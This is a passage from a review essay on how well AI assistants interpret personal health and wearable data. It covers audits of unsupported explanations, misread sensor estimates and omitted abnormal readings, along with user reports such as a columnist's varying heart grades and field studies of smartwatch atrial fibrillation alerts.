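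More data did not reliably reduce overreach. In StudentLife, the average score with the open prompt was 0.170 with the least data and 0.168 with the most. It fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, but much of the decline came from Llama, whose scores dropped to 0.016 in both. A model that small may repeat a long block of data instead of explaining it. GPT-5 nano's score rose slightly in all three datasets.

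Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can make an explanation plausible without showing that it is true. For example, a deadline in the user's calendar can make "academic pressure" sound like a finding. This is a concern for commercial assistants because they encourage users to connect as many data sources as possible.

Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, tested similar instructions on summaries of menstrual-health data. They used software to generate 500 one-day records with realistic gaps. GPT-4o and two smaller models summarised each record without the instructions, with them, and with them plus plain-language definitions of medical terms. Across the 4,500 summaries, the instructions helped most with preserving the uncertainty in the record. The summaries also became harder to read and more technical, and the effect on omissions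 varied by model.

Part of that improvement may be superficial. For incomplete or uncertain records, Ayadi and colleagues checked whether claims about matters such as cycle phase or trends contained hedging words like "may" or "likely". A model can do well on this measure by hedging every sentence, including those the record fully supports.

### How far to trust the overreach scores

The judge could see which prompt produced each explanation, so it may have scored the bounded ones more leniently. One of its criteria is whether the explanation hedges enough, and the bounded prompt told models to hedge. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from the scoring.

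Two of the paper's authors independently scored 100 explanations. They agreed in 75% of cases on whether there was any overreach, and in 86% on the individual questions. Most answers to the individual questions are no, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each answered yes at random to 15% of the questions would agree about 75% of the time. On the overall score, the two authors differed by 0.091 on average, more than the bounded prompt's average effect of 0.052 to 0.070. Random disagreements average out over thousands of explanations, but a consistent bias in the judge would not. These figures don't test for such a bias, because they compare the authors with each other and not with the judge.

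Studies of radiology reports suggest such a bias is plausible. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), most combinations of model and prompt counted too many errors when experts had found fewer than six, and too few when experts had found more. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) also reports that model judges flag too many discrepancies and have trouble telling serious errors from harmless variations. The explanations in the student audit averaged fewer than three problems each, so the judge may have overcounted. The ranking of problems, with unsupported causes well ahead of timing errors, seems more reliable than the exact scores.

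The judge also had to ignore outside knowledge, which is stricter than good medical practice. It is sensible to tell a student that "days like this are common and usually have no particular cause," but that claim relies on a base rate that three days of data can't provide. A rule against all outside knowledge could discourage the most useful kind of caution.

All three models that wrote the explanations were small and far behind the leading models of late 2026. Larger models can also make unsupported claims. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) found that such claims were the main failure in 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But summarising a trial differs from explaining someone's bad day, so the rate of unsupported claims in current assistants' explanations is still unknown. The student audit also involved no users, so it can't show whether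 people notice unsupported claims, believe them or act on them.

### Estimates that models treat as facts

An explanation can also go beyond the data by treating a derived measurement as a direct one. When software estimates heart rhythm from a watch's optical sensor, the language model may receive only the word "regular". Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Derived Measurements Mislead*, tested what models do when that word is wrong. They used 50,000 four-minute recordings from 1,275 hospital patients, each pairing an optical signal with a simultaneous electrocardiogram (ECG). The researchers used the ECG to check the optical reading and did not show it to the models.

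The study tested for two kinds of error. In the first, the optical reading was "regular" but the ECG showed an irregular rhythm, and the model had to call the reading trustworthy or suspect. In the main test, Qwen3-8B trusted all 300 of these misleading readings. In the second, both signals were regular, but the prompt added a history of severe atrial fibrillation. Qwen3-8B had accepted 297 of these readings when the history was neutral, but it rejected all 297 when the history was severe. Larger models did little better in an earlier round. GPT-5.5 trusted every misleading reading and rejected 93% of the good ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trusted 94% of the misleading readings and rejected 83% of the good ones.

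These rates come from cases chosen to provoke the error, and Guo and colleagues stress that they do not estimate how often it happens. The model also could not distinguish the 300 misleading readings from correct ones. Among the test recordings with a clear result, the ECG contradicted 401 of 2,552 "regular" readings, or 16%. A model that must answer "trustworthy" or "suspect" will therefore be right most often if it always answers "trustworthy", which means accepting every misleading reading. A calibrated assistant would give about 84% confidence that the rhythm is regular, but the test did not allow that answer. The second kind of error is also debatable, since a history of atrial fibrillation is a legitimate reason to doubt a reassuring reading.

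The more useful part of the study tests how the model responds to information about a reading's reliability. A separate program examined the optical signal and estimated the probability that the rhythm reading was unreliable. The language model received this estimate and could revise its answer. The researchers measured the share of errors it corrected, then repeated the test with an estimate from a different patient's recording. If the model corrects as many errors with the wrong patient's estimate, it is reacting to the mere presence of a warning or reassurance. The researchers also measured unnecessary checking, which is how often the model asked to verify a good reading it had previously accepted.

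The study compared two versions of the reliability program. Both learned from optical signals labelled as reliable or unreliable, and one also learned from a model that used the matching ECGs.

| Measure | Standard program | ECG-trained program | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading readings: errors corrected | 40.11% | 44.83% | +4.72 |
| Misleading readings: advantage over another patient's estimate | 21.67 points | 26.17 points | +4.50 |
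| Good readings: errors corrected | 94.39% | 96.21% | +1.82 |
| Good readings: advantage over another patient's estimate | 15.82 points | 22.51 points | +6.69 |
| Unnecessary checking | 2.89% | 3.56% | +0.67 |

The gains of 1.82 to 6.69 percentage points therefore measure the benefit of a better reliability estimate over an ordinary one. The benefit over having no estimate is larger, because the model initially got all of these answers wrong. With the better program, 55% of the misleading readings still led to wrong answers. Some of these errors presumably came from the program, which can rate a bad reading as reliable.

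Unnecessary checking looks rare, but the measure covers only 150 regular readings. The researchers also tested 150 irregular readings that the ECG had confirmed, but the model's responses called for verification of every one before it received any estimate, so these readings could not count towards the measure. That caution is reasonable because the ECG confirmed only 58% of "irregular" readings among the clear test recordings.

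A smaller test used heart rate, which consumer assistants receive more often than rhythm. One clinician rated reports on 25 cases for correctness, safety and usefulness on a scale of 1 to 5. In 12 cases the optical sensor had missed a fast heart rate, and adding the reliability estimate raised the average rating from 2.33 to 4.92. In the 13 cases with accurate readings, the average rose from 3.62 to 4.77, so the improvement did not come merely from recommending more checks. With one clinician and so few cases, the result is promising but not conclusive.

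Hospital patients have more rhythm problems than most watch owners and move less, which affects the optical signal, so the percentages won't carry over to watches. The underlying problem probably will, because an assistant that receives only a finished value can't detect a loose sensor. This problem may also explain some harsh assessments, such as the failing heart grade that relied partly on a watch's fitness estimate. Device makers could help by sending a reliability estimate with each derived value.

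### Summaries that leave out abnormal readings

A summary that claims no unsupported causes can still omit the most important reading. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, tested for such omissions using 100 days of home-monitoring data from people with dementia. The data included heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, movement and sleep. The researchers used fixed rules to identify abnormal readings, such as an upper blood pressure number above 140, and counted how many each summary mentioned.

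When four open models received the raw data as text, their summaries mentioned between 0% and 2.1% of the abnormalities. When they also received averages, extremes and abnormality flags computed in advance, their summaries mentioned 19% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries, based on charts with the limits marked, mentioned 46%. Only Gemini received charts, so its higher score could be due to the charts or the model. Its summaries also mentioned every abnormality that lasted at least half an hour, but there may have been as few as five of these, since the other models' scores on them were all multiples of 20%.

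The near-zero figures for raw data partly reflect the scoring and the prompts. A summary got credit only if it named the measurement and explicitly called it abnormal, so "blood pressure reached 177" would count as a miss. The prompts for the other two methods included the normal ranges and an instruction to write "abnormally high", both of which the raw-data prompt lacked.

Some of the errors are serious by any scoring method. One patient had a systolic blood pressure of 177, but the summary stated that blood pressure "remained within normal limits". Another patient's reached 188 in the afternoon and stayed above 170 in several readings over the next three hours. The summary gave a peak of 150 and placed it between 13:00 and 13:30, before the high readings began. The models gave false reassurance even though they had been instructed to write only what the data supported. Clear writing did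 not indicate accuracy either. A model judge gave Llama 3 8B's summaries of raw data 4 out of 5 for clarity, the joint highest score in the study, although they mentioned none of the abnormalities.

Other audits describe similar faults. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) lists confused dates, invented values and misread task statuses. *ClinicalMC* (2026), a test of clinical decisions over several stages of an illness, lists failure to notice small but important changes in laboratory results as one of the main types of error.

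Letting models run calculations helps, but less with questions about change. Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *VitalAgent*, gave a model 29 tools for analysing heart signals. It correctly answered 86% of questions about the current few minutes or less, such as "What is my current heart rate?", but only 56% of questions that required comparing or combining several periods. In three quarters of all its failures, the tools ran successfully but the final answer was wrong.

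The same study tested whether a language model's judgement improves alerts. A conventional detector monitored 69 people with 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation over 90 hours, and the language model judged how urgent each possible alert was. Adding the model cut missed episodes from 35 to 32 but raised false alerts from 3.4 to 3.9 an hour, or about 40 more in total. The trade-off is worthwhile only if catching an episode does over 13 times as much good as a false alert does harm. The researchers saw no clear net benefit.

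### Reasoning about the causes of laboratory results

Users also ask what caused a blood test result. Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios*, wrote 99 questions about eight common tests, including A1c, creatinine and LDL cholesterol. A third were about association, such as whether older smokers have a higher A1c than young non-smokers. A third were about intervention, such as what happens to A1c if a patient quits smoking. The rest were counterfactual, such as whether a patient's A1c would still be 8.2 if she had never smoked. Two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.2 8B, answered all the questions, and four medically trained raters marked each answer right or wrong.

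Of the 66 answers of each type, a majority of raters accepted 60 about intervention, 54 about counterfactuals and 45 about association. Bhasuran and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models were weakest on counterfactuals, citing an agreement rate of only 0.04 on questions with the answer "altered outcome". This low rate seems to have more to do with wording, because o1 tended to write "altered outcome" where Llama wrote "decrease".

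The paper reports AUROCs of 0.80 for o1 and 0.73 for Llama, but these come from comparing each rater's marks with the majority's. They therefore measure how consistently the raters judged each model, not how well the models reasoned. The reported specificities also differ between the abstract (0.93 and 0.80) and the results section (0.70 and 0.62).

The raters gave their best marks to answers that traced a plausible biological path from cause to result, but the judge in the student audit could mark such a path as a speculative mechanism. The two standards suit different claims. Medical knowledge can support the claim that quitting smoking tends to lower A1c, but not that smoking raised this patient's A1c to 8.2. To support the second claim, an assistant would need to rule out diet, weight, medicines and inherited risk, which it can't do from one result in a record.

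Plausibility is also an unreliable guide to whether an answer is right. All four raters accepted o1's statement that smoking has no direct, immediate effect on LDL cholesterol, yet they also gave Llama top marks for predicting that a man's LDL would fall if he quit smoking and explaining how.

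## Reports from people who gave assistants their own records

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, received the failing heart grade mentioned earlier when he tested ChatGPT Health on himself in January 2026. The service was then open only to people from a waiting list. Fowler gave it ten years of Apple Watch data, with 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to grade his heart. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran his column, under the title *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

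### The grades and the doctors' opinions

Fowler first asked ChatGPT for recommendations and red flags. It told him to see his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate and congratulated him on his sleep and activity. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F. When he objected, it apologised, called the grades "a blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data" and said his medical records would make the score more useful. He connected them and got a D. When he asked again later, he got a C, and further repeats ranged from F to B. Anthropic's Claude first gave him a C, then grades between C and B-minus.

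Fowler's doctor rejected the F. He said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the assistant wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called ChatGPT's assessment "baseless". Their opinions are good evidence that the F was wrong about his heart health, although someone at low risk of a heart attack can still be unfit.

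The doctor also ordered another blood test, which included lipoprotein(a), a fat-carrying particle linked to heart disease. Fowler notes that neither assistant had suggested it. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) asks whether Fowler needed the test, or whether the doctor ordered it partly to reassure him. If it was for reassurance, the F led to an extra test for a healthy man.

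### Where the grades went wrong

Much of the bad grade came from VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring it takes a treadmill and a mask, and the watch only estimates it. Apple says it has validated its fitness measures, but independent researchers found that the estimates run low by an average of 13%, so someone with a true value of 40 might see about 35. Averaging ten years of readings doesn't fix this, because it reduces random error but not a consistent underestimate. ChatGPT treated the estimate as a fact, as models did with heart rhythm readings in the controlled tests, even though it also had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol.

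ChatGPT also seems to have treated differences between Fowler's watches as changes in his heart. When it charted his resting heart rate, he noticed big swings whenever he got a new Apple Watch. Apple told him it keeps improving those measurements, which could make old and new readings differ. An assistant could check for this by comparing the last weeks on the old watch with the first weeks on the new one. A jump that appears on the day of the change and then stays is more likely to come from the watch.

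In some conversations ChatGPT lost track of Fowler's sex, age and recent vital signs, and it sometimes ignored blood tests it had access to. Normal fitness depends on age and sex, so an assistant without that information may compare a user with people of a different age or sex.

The assistants' remaining mistake was giving a grade at all. Fowler asks why they didn't say they couldn't do it. They refused to estimate the age at which he might die, but a longevity grade is much the same prediction in a form that nobody can check. A better answer would have described what the record supports about, for example, his activity or cholesterol, and explained that this isn't enough to justify a letter grade. Fowler found ChatGPT useful for charts and for narrow questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children.

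Both companies replied that their products are not for clinical assessment but can help people prepare for a doctor's visit or plan their exercise. Anthropic added that Claude has no separate version trained for health and can offer only general context. These limits are reasonable, but the assistants had gone beyond them by grading his heart health.

### What the changing grades reveal

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so asking the same question in a new conversation can produce a different answer. Repeated sampling, described earlier, uses this variation to measure confidence, and Fowler in effect did it by hand. His grades ranged from F to B, which suggests that his data barely determined the answer. Yet Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data*, notes that both assistants presented their grades as meaningful summaries, not as uncertain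 estimates.

Fowler doesn't report how often each grade came up. If F, D, C and B were equally likely, a user who asked three times would see at least two different grades 94% of the time. Inconsistency is easier to miss when one grade is much more common than the others. If the assistant gave a C 80% of the time and an F otherwise, all three grades would match about half the time, and the user would see no sign of a problem.

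Some of the variation may come from how ChatGPT used the data rather than from uncertainty about the heart. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the wild swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh the connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. An answer that uses the blood tests will differ from one that leaves them out, and reading the whole record every time would fix that.

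Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. Claude's grades varied less than ChatGPT's, but Claude also relied on the watch's fitness estimate, which it graded D-plus. The spread of repeated answers is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of the uncertainty than a full measure of it.

OpenAI told Fowler that it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. The answers should improve if ChatGPT uses the same complete data each time. If OpenAI only makes ChatGPT give its most likely grade every time, users will consistently get a D and no longer see the variation that was their only sign that the grade was close to arbitrary.

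### Other false alarms

In *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?*, Weinstock (2026) describes how ChatGPT frightened her and then calmed her down within one conversation. A blood test had shown her ferritin, a protein that stores iron, at 204 micrograms per litre (over 150 counted as high) and her vitamin B12 at more than double the normal level. She couldn't reach her doctor over the weekend, so she asked ChatGPT why both were raised and told it nothing else. It replied that the combination can point to liver disease, chronic inflammation, blood disorders or, less commonly, some cancers.

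ChatGPT didn't ask for Weinstock's age, sex or supplement use until she had asked in a panic whether she had liver disease. She took many supplements, and two weeks earlier she'd had a vitamin infusion that she thought contained vitamin B. That probably explained the B12 result, leaving only a slightly raised ferritin, which ChatGPT attributed to mild inflammation. Weinstock later spoke to her doctor but doesn't report a diagnosis, so the harmless explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

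Nothing in the frightening list was false, and it included hedges such as "can sometimes point toward". But ChatGPT treated the two results as a pattern before asking whether something ordinary explained one of them. Asking about supplements first might have spared her the fright.

In July, Amanda Caswell reported a simpler error in *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*, published in Tom's Guide. A user can often recognise a false statement like this at once. A heart grade is harder to check, and Fowler needed a doctor and a cardiologist to judge his.

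Boxall's review of Google's health features is more about wearables than assistants. He made a medical appointment because of his data, though he doesn't say that a particular Google warning prompted it. The clinicians dismissed the data and found nothing wrong. He thinks getting checked was good, but he wonders whether years of increasingly detailed readings have made him too aware of small changes.

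### Readings that led to a diagnosis or changed treatment

Thomas Mills, who writes about politics in North Carolina, credits Claude with helping him reach the right doctor (PoliticsNC, *Wilson's disease, Bing-Neel, and the promise of technology*). Mills had lived for 22 years with Waldenström's macroglobulinemia, a rare and slow-growing blood cancer, when he began having painful headaches in January 2026. His primary care provider suspected an inflamed artery, but an ophthalmologist thought this unlikely. A scan showed slight swelling around the optic nerve.

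In March, Mills asked Claude about three abnormal blood results. It listed five possible causes, including blood cancers, and suggested seeing a haematologist. He then told it about the Waldenström's, the headaches and the scan. Claude raised Bing-Neel syndrome, a rare complication in which the cancer cells enter the central nervous system. It said confirming this would take a lumbar puncture (a procedure to collect spinal fluid) and urged him to ask for an urgent referral.

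Mills saw a specialist in April, and a bone marrow biopsy and lumbar puncture confirmed Bing-Neel syndrome. By then the swelling had grown into a lesion a centimetre wide. The ophthalmologist had thought it was a type of tumour that is usually benign, and Mills believes the ophthalmologist would otherwise have ordered a risky biopsy of it. After 38 days on a targeted drug, the lesion was gone. His doctors might have found the cause without Claude, but his next appointment with the rheumatologist was not until June.

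Claude gave Mills much the same kind of answer as ChatGPT gave Weinstock, a list of possible causes, including cancer, for a few abnormal results. Cancer was a more likely cause for Mills, who already had a cancer that can cause this complication, than for Weinstock, who had recently had a vitamin infusion. In both conversations, the user's history helped more to identify the cause than the results did.

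Silicon Canals, retelling a TechCrunch story, describes Conno Christou, a 35-year-old founder who had chemotherapy for an aggressive lymphoma. His final scan was ambiguous, and his oncologist began to discuss radiotherapy near the heart and lungs. Christou gave Claude his three PET scans and an MRI. Claude estimated a probability of about 90% that the cause was harmless and that his thymus (an immune gland in the chest) had become active again after chemotherapy. He asked more specialists, the fourth doctor agreed, and he did not have the radiotherapy.

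If the harmless explanation was right, Christou avoided a risky treatment. But it would take dozens of such claims, not one success, to judge whether Claude's 90% was calibrated. Also, the confirmation was another doctor's opinion, and Silicon Canals mentions no later scan or biopsy.

Christou had four years of good blood tests, a Whoop band and an Oura ring, but none of them had revealed his cancer. Doctors found the tumour by accident on a scan before an operation for a blood clot. It was only about three months old, so most of his data predated it. An assistant could have correctly called his record excellent while the tumour was growing.

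MedCity News also reports a possible benefit from ChatGPT Health. Amy Gleason, a US health official, said that her daughter, who has a rare autoimmune disease, had been turned down for a trial of a new treatment because her records listed ulcerative colitis. ChatGPT Health suggested that she instead had a milder form of colitis that would not exclude her. It also found a note in an old tonsil biopsy report that recommended checking for autoimmune disease. Gleason says nobody had noticed the note. Anyone can verify it by reading the report, but the new diagnosis needs a doctor's judgement, and MedCity News doesn't say whether a doctor or the trial's staff accepted it.

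### What individual reports can establish

Fowler's test shows that a released assistant could give one person's heart both an F and a B, and Mills's case shows that an assistant can point to a rare diagnosis that turns out to be right. We can't tell from either how often this happens, because newspapers might print the same handful of stories whether baseless alarms were rare or common. Among a million people who gave an assistant their records, 1,000 would have a story to tell if 0.1% got a baseless alarm, and 100,000 would if 10% did.

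Published reports are also a selected sample, since an assistant's failures make news and companies have reason to publicize its successes. OpenAI describes Lauren Bannon, whose conversations with ChatGPT led to a scan that found thyroid cancer, though she seems to have asked mostly about symptoms rather than her records. Someone who had a lumbar puncture because of an assistant's suggestion and turned out to be healthy is less likely to write an essay about it. Ordinary help also makes a less dramatic story. KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* describes a 76-year-old who had Claude explain two mildly abnormal results while she waited for her doctor to reply. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT Health for a week*, the reviewer found that the main benefit was knowing what to ask a doctor.

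False reassurance is probably the hardest failure to find through user reports, because people who wrongly believe they are well may not learn otherwise for years. None of these users reports it, but that isn't evidence that it is rare.

Ticong, MedCity News and an OECD incident database entry, *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data*, all retell Fowler's test and could be mistaken for separate cases. The entry's machine-written summary calls the grades "diagnoses", although Fowler never asked whether he had heart disease.

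Users' own accuracy figures need similar care. In *I Gave Claude Code 9.5 Years of Health Data*, u/ThatAi_guy reports that Claude used his watch data to build a model that detects episodes of his thyroid disease with about 98% accuracy. But if he was ill on 5% of days, a model that never gave a warning would be 95% accurate. He also checked the model against one past episode, his most recent, and it would have warned him some weeks before his blood tests showed it.

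### Changes since January

ChatGPT's health features have changed a lot since Fowler's test. When OpenAI opened them to US adults in July, it said that physicians had tested them extensively and that newer models were better at explaining uncertainty and asking for missing context. Users can now review their conditions and medications, add family history and correct outdated information, which should help with forgotten details. But in the launch announcement, OpenAI didn't mention fitness estimates, switching watches or whether repeated questions get the same answer. In Weinstock's October column, ChatGPT still gave her the list of diseases before it asked about supplements, though she doesn't say which model she used.

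Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Fowler's test on the newer models, though it would be easy to do. A tester could ask the same question about the same record in 20 new conversations, count the different answers, and check whether any of them mentions the changes of watch. The result matters more now that OpenAI lets ChatGPT report new trends unasked. Fowler got his F after asking for a grade, but a user who buys a new watch might now get a message about a change in heart rate that didn't happen, without having asked anything.

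## Field studies: how often alerts and incidental findings prove right

Individual reports can't show how often a warning is right, but a study that follows everyone who gets one can come closer. The largest such studies are of watches that look for atrial fibrillation, but anyone who tries to count an AI assistant's correct warnings will face the same problems. The condition may have gone by the time somebody checks, and most people who get a warning may never be checked.

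### The Apple, Huawei and Fitbit studies

All three studies enrolled people through an app and used the optical pulse sensor in a watch or band. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) followed 419,297 Apple Watch owners. Anyone who got an alert could see a study doctor by video and then receive an ECG patch, a stick-on device that records the heart rhythm for up to a week. *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) used much the same method with 455,699 Fitbit users.

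In *Mobile photoplethysmographic technology to detect atrial fibrillation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied 187,912 users of Huawei devices in China. Clinicians followed up the alerts with an examination, an ordinary ECG or a 24-hour recording.

| | Apple | Huawei | Fitbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 419,297 | 187,912 | 455,699 |
| Typical age | 41 | 35 | 47 |
| Length of monitoring | median 117 days | at least 14 days advised | median 122 days |
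| People who got an alert | 2,161 (0.52%) | 424 (0.23%) | 4,728 (1.0%) |
| Of those, people with a usable follow-up | 450 (21%) | 262 (62%) | 1,057 (22%) |
| Of those, people with atrial fibrillation | 34% | 87% | 32% |
| Agreement during simultaneous recording | 84% | not measured | 98% |

Alerts were rare mainly because the participants were young. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3.1% of people aged 65 or over got an alert in the Apple study and 3.6% in the Fitbit study. Among younger Fitbit users, 0.7% did.

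The devices also need a lot of evidence before they send an alert. The Apple Watch in the study sampled the pulse for one minute every two hours, and more often after an irregular reading. It alerted its owner when five out of six samples were irregular. Fitbit's software worked only while the wearer was still, and it sent an alert only if the pulse was irregular for at least 30 minutes. These rules prevent false alarms but miss episodes that are short or happen during movement. Of the 340 Fitbit users whose patches showed atrial fibrillation, 75 had it only while awake.

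Stanford Medicine (2019), whose researchers ran the Apple study, presented the 0.52% alert rate as reassurance against fears of too many alerts. That is fair for an individual owner, but Johnson and colleagues estimate that 560 million people use such devices. At an average alert rate of 0.8%, about 4.5 million people would get an alert, and a week of ECG for each would take 31 million days of recording. Johnson and colleagues expect this to confirm 3.5 million cases, which seems too high. If a patch confirmed a third of the people alerted, as in the two studies, the total would be about 1.5 million.

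### Why a later patch confirmed only a third

Some alerts may have been right even though the patch found no atrial fibrillation, so the 34% and 32% don't imply that two thirds of the alerts were false. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, and participants put on the patch an average of 13 days after the alert in the Apple study and a median of 19 days after it in the Fitbit study. Among Fitbit users whose patch did show atrial fibrillation, the longest episode had a median length of seven hours. If someone had one such episode a month, at a random time, a patch worn for a week would catch one only about 20% of the time. The patch would usually show nothing even though the alert was right.

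The researchers could check the alerts more directly when a watch sent another one while its owner was wearing the patch. In the Apple study, the patch showed atrial fibrillation at the same moment for 72 of 86 people (84%). In the Fitbit study, it did so for 221 of 225 (98%), after the researchers excluded 16 people whose recordings they couldn't interpret.

These percentages are probably too high for a first alert. Everyone in the comparison had already had one alert, and about a third of those who wore a patch had atrial fibrillation that week. Because of this high base rate, Lubitz and colleagues expect a lower figure for first alerts in the general population.

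That lower figure is hard to calculate with Bayes' rule, because false alarms seem to cluster in certain people. Among the 717 Fitbit users whose patch report showed no atrial fibrillation, 11 (1.5%) got another alert during the week with the patch. If every participant had false alerts at that weekly rate, about 24% would have had one within four months, but only 1.0% got any alert. The hypertension alert also tended to flag the same people repeatedly.

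If the people who returned patches were typical, between about a third and 98% of first alerts were right. An assistant explaining such an alert shouldn't quote either figure alone, because the evidence doesn't establish that most of these alerts are false or that 98% are accurate.

The Huawei study confirmed 87% without simultaneous recording, probably because its software selects a different kind of patient. It checks the pulse every ten minutes and sends an alert only if a large enough share of the readings are irregular. Its designers set that threshold to keep the positive predictive value above 85%. People who meet it are likely to be in atrial fibrillation much of the time, so even a short ECG can detect it. The clinicians presumably also knew that the device had flagged the person, which may have influenced some diagnoses.

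Guo and colleagues also report a predictive value of 91.6% for the optical signals, but that figure isn't comparable with the 84% and 98%. They appear to have counted every irregular reading from a person with a confirmed diagnosis as correct. The 262 people had 203,985 such readings, an average of nearly 800 each, so those who were almost always in atrial fibrillation dominate the figure.

### How much the missing patches could change the estimate

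Of the 2,161 people who got an alert in the Apple study, 945 had the video visit, 658 were sent a patch and 450 returned one with usable data, according to MedTech Dive. The 34% figure comes only from those 450 people. The true share among everyone alerted could be anywhere from 7% (153 of 2,161), if none of the other 1,711 would have had atrial fibrillation on a patch, to 86%, if all of them would have. The same calculation gives 7% to 85% for Fitbit and 54% to 92% for Huawei, where a larger share of people completed the follow-up.

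The published margin of error for the Apple result is 29% to 39%. It accounts only for chance variation in a sample of 450 patches, not for any differences between the people who returned their patches and those who didn't. The margin was wider than planned because fewer patches came back than the researchers expected.

The truth is unlikely to be near either extreme. In a survey at the end of the Fitbit study, 256 of 773 people (33%) who had attended the video visit after an alert reported a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, as did 198 of 791 (25%) who had skipped it. Skipping the visit was therefore not a sign that the alert was false. The most common reason people gave for not attending was that they had talked to their own doctor instead. But only about a quarter of those who skipped the visit answered the survey, and people with a diagnosis may have been more likely to reply.

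The estimate of a third could be too low because of who was left out. Fitbit users who had the video visit were slightly younger and had fewer heart and circulation problems than those who didn't. The researchers also excluded 142 people after the visit because they already had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or took anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots), and many of their alerts were probably correct.

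*Racial and Ethnic Representation and Study Engagement* (Nguyen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that Black and Hispanic participants in the Apple study had about 40% lower odds of completing the first visit after an alert than White participants, and Asian participants had 60% lower odds. The result therefore describes some groups better than others, though these differences don't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

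The surveys also suggest that the watches missed many cases. In the Apple study, 404 of 929 respondents who had received an alert reported a new diagnosis, but so did 3,070 of the 293,015 who had not, according to MedTech Dive. About 88% of the reported diagnoses therefore came from people who had received no alert. This count is rough, because a new diagnosis in 1% of people within months seems high at an average age of 41, and a small share of mistaken answers among 293,000 people produces thousands of apparent cases.

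The best measurement of missed cases comes from the week when Fitbit users wore ECG patches. The watch alerted 67.6% of those whose patch showed atrial fibrillation. It had already flagged these users once, so it may miss a larger share of cases in other people. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity in ordinary owners is unknown and that nobody should use a watch to rule out atrial fibrillation. An assistant that finds no irregular rhythm alerts in a five-year record should not treat their absence as evidence that the rhythm was normal throughout.

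### False alarms and missed care in one study

The Omron Heart Study, which ran in Japan from 2022 to 2023, avoided the problem of the late patch by using a home blood pressure monitor that also records a 30-second ECG. The participants were at least 60 years old, took medicine for hypertension and had no known atrial fibrillation (AF). Each received a monitor and was told to take two measurements every morning and two every evening for three months. If the software detected a suspicious rhythm, the app displayed "possible AF" and advised the user to consult a doctor.

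Of the 3,820 people in the analysis, 1,700 (45%) got at least one such alert. Three heart specialists independently read each flagged recording, and at least two had to see atrial fibrillation to confirm it. They confirmed it in 220 people, or 12.9% of those who had an alert. This is a much lower share than in the watch studies. The rhythm returning to normal before anyone checked can't be the reason, because the specialists read the same recordings that had set off the alerts.

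Many people with atrial fibrillation also went without care. According to *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*, only 399 of the 1,700 (23.5%) said they had visited a clinic or hospital because of the alert within three months. Among the 175 who gave a usable date, the median delay was 28 days. By three months, 289 people had undergone further tests, 35 had been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 18 had started anticoagulants. Another 80 reported a diagnosis by the end of the year, for a total of 115.

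Subtracting the 115 diagnoses from the 220 people with confirmed atrial fibrillation leaves an estimated 105 (48%) who still had no diagnosis from their own doctors after 12 months. The true number could be higher, because the 115 diagnoses came from everyone who had an alert and some may belong to people outside the 220. It could also be lower, because 44 of the 220 did not answer the 12-month questionnaire and some of them may have had a diagnosis by then.

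None of the participants knew whether they were among the 220. The specialists read the recordings after the three months were over, and the researchers withheld the results to see what people would do with an alert alone. Someone who ignored an alert on the assumption that it was false would have been right about 87% of the time. By the threshold rule for alerts, a 12.9% chance of atrial fibrillation justifies a visit if the benefit of finding it is nearly seven times the harm of an unnecessary visit. That may well be true for a 75-year-old at high risk of stroke, but it is less clear for a healthy 60-year-old.

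People took the strength of the evidence into account. Those who got alerts on two days in a row had 2.2 times the odds of seeking care, which is sensible if repeated alerts are more often right. Those with no palpitations on the day of the alert had about half the odds, but this is a weaker reason not to seek care, since atrial fibrillation often causes no symptoms.

Seeking care did not always lead to a diagnosis. If the 399 people who sought care were a random sample of those with alerts, about 51 of them had atrial fibrillation on their recordings, but only 35 people had a diagnosis at three months. Some clinicians presumably found a normal rhythm at the visit, and the paper suggests that others may have doubted the device. The participants had volunteered for a heart study, so fewer people might respond to alerts in ordinary use.

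Better accuracy would reduce the false alarms, but it wouldn't by itself get people to see a doctor. An assistant with access to the recordings could perhaps help with both problems by telling a user whether the monitor had flagged one of 300 recordings or 40 of them, and suggesting that they bring those traces to an appointment. The Omron study didn't test this.

### Why repeated measurement flags so many people

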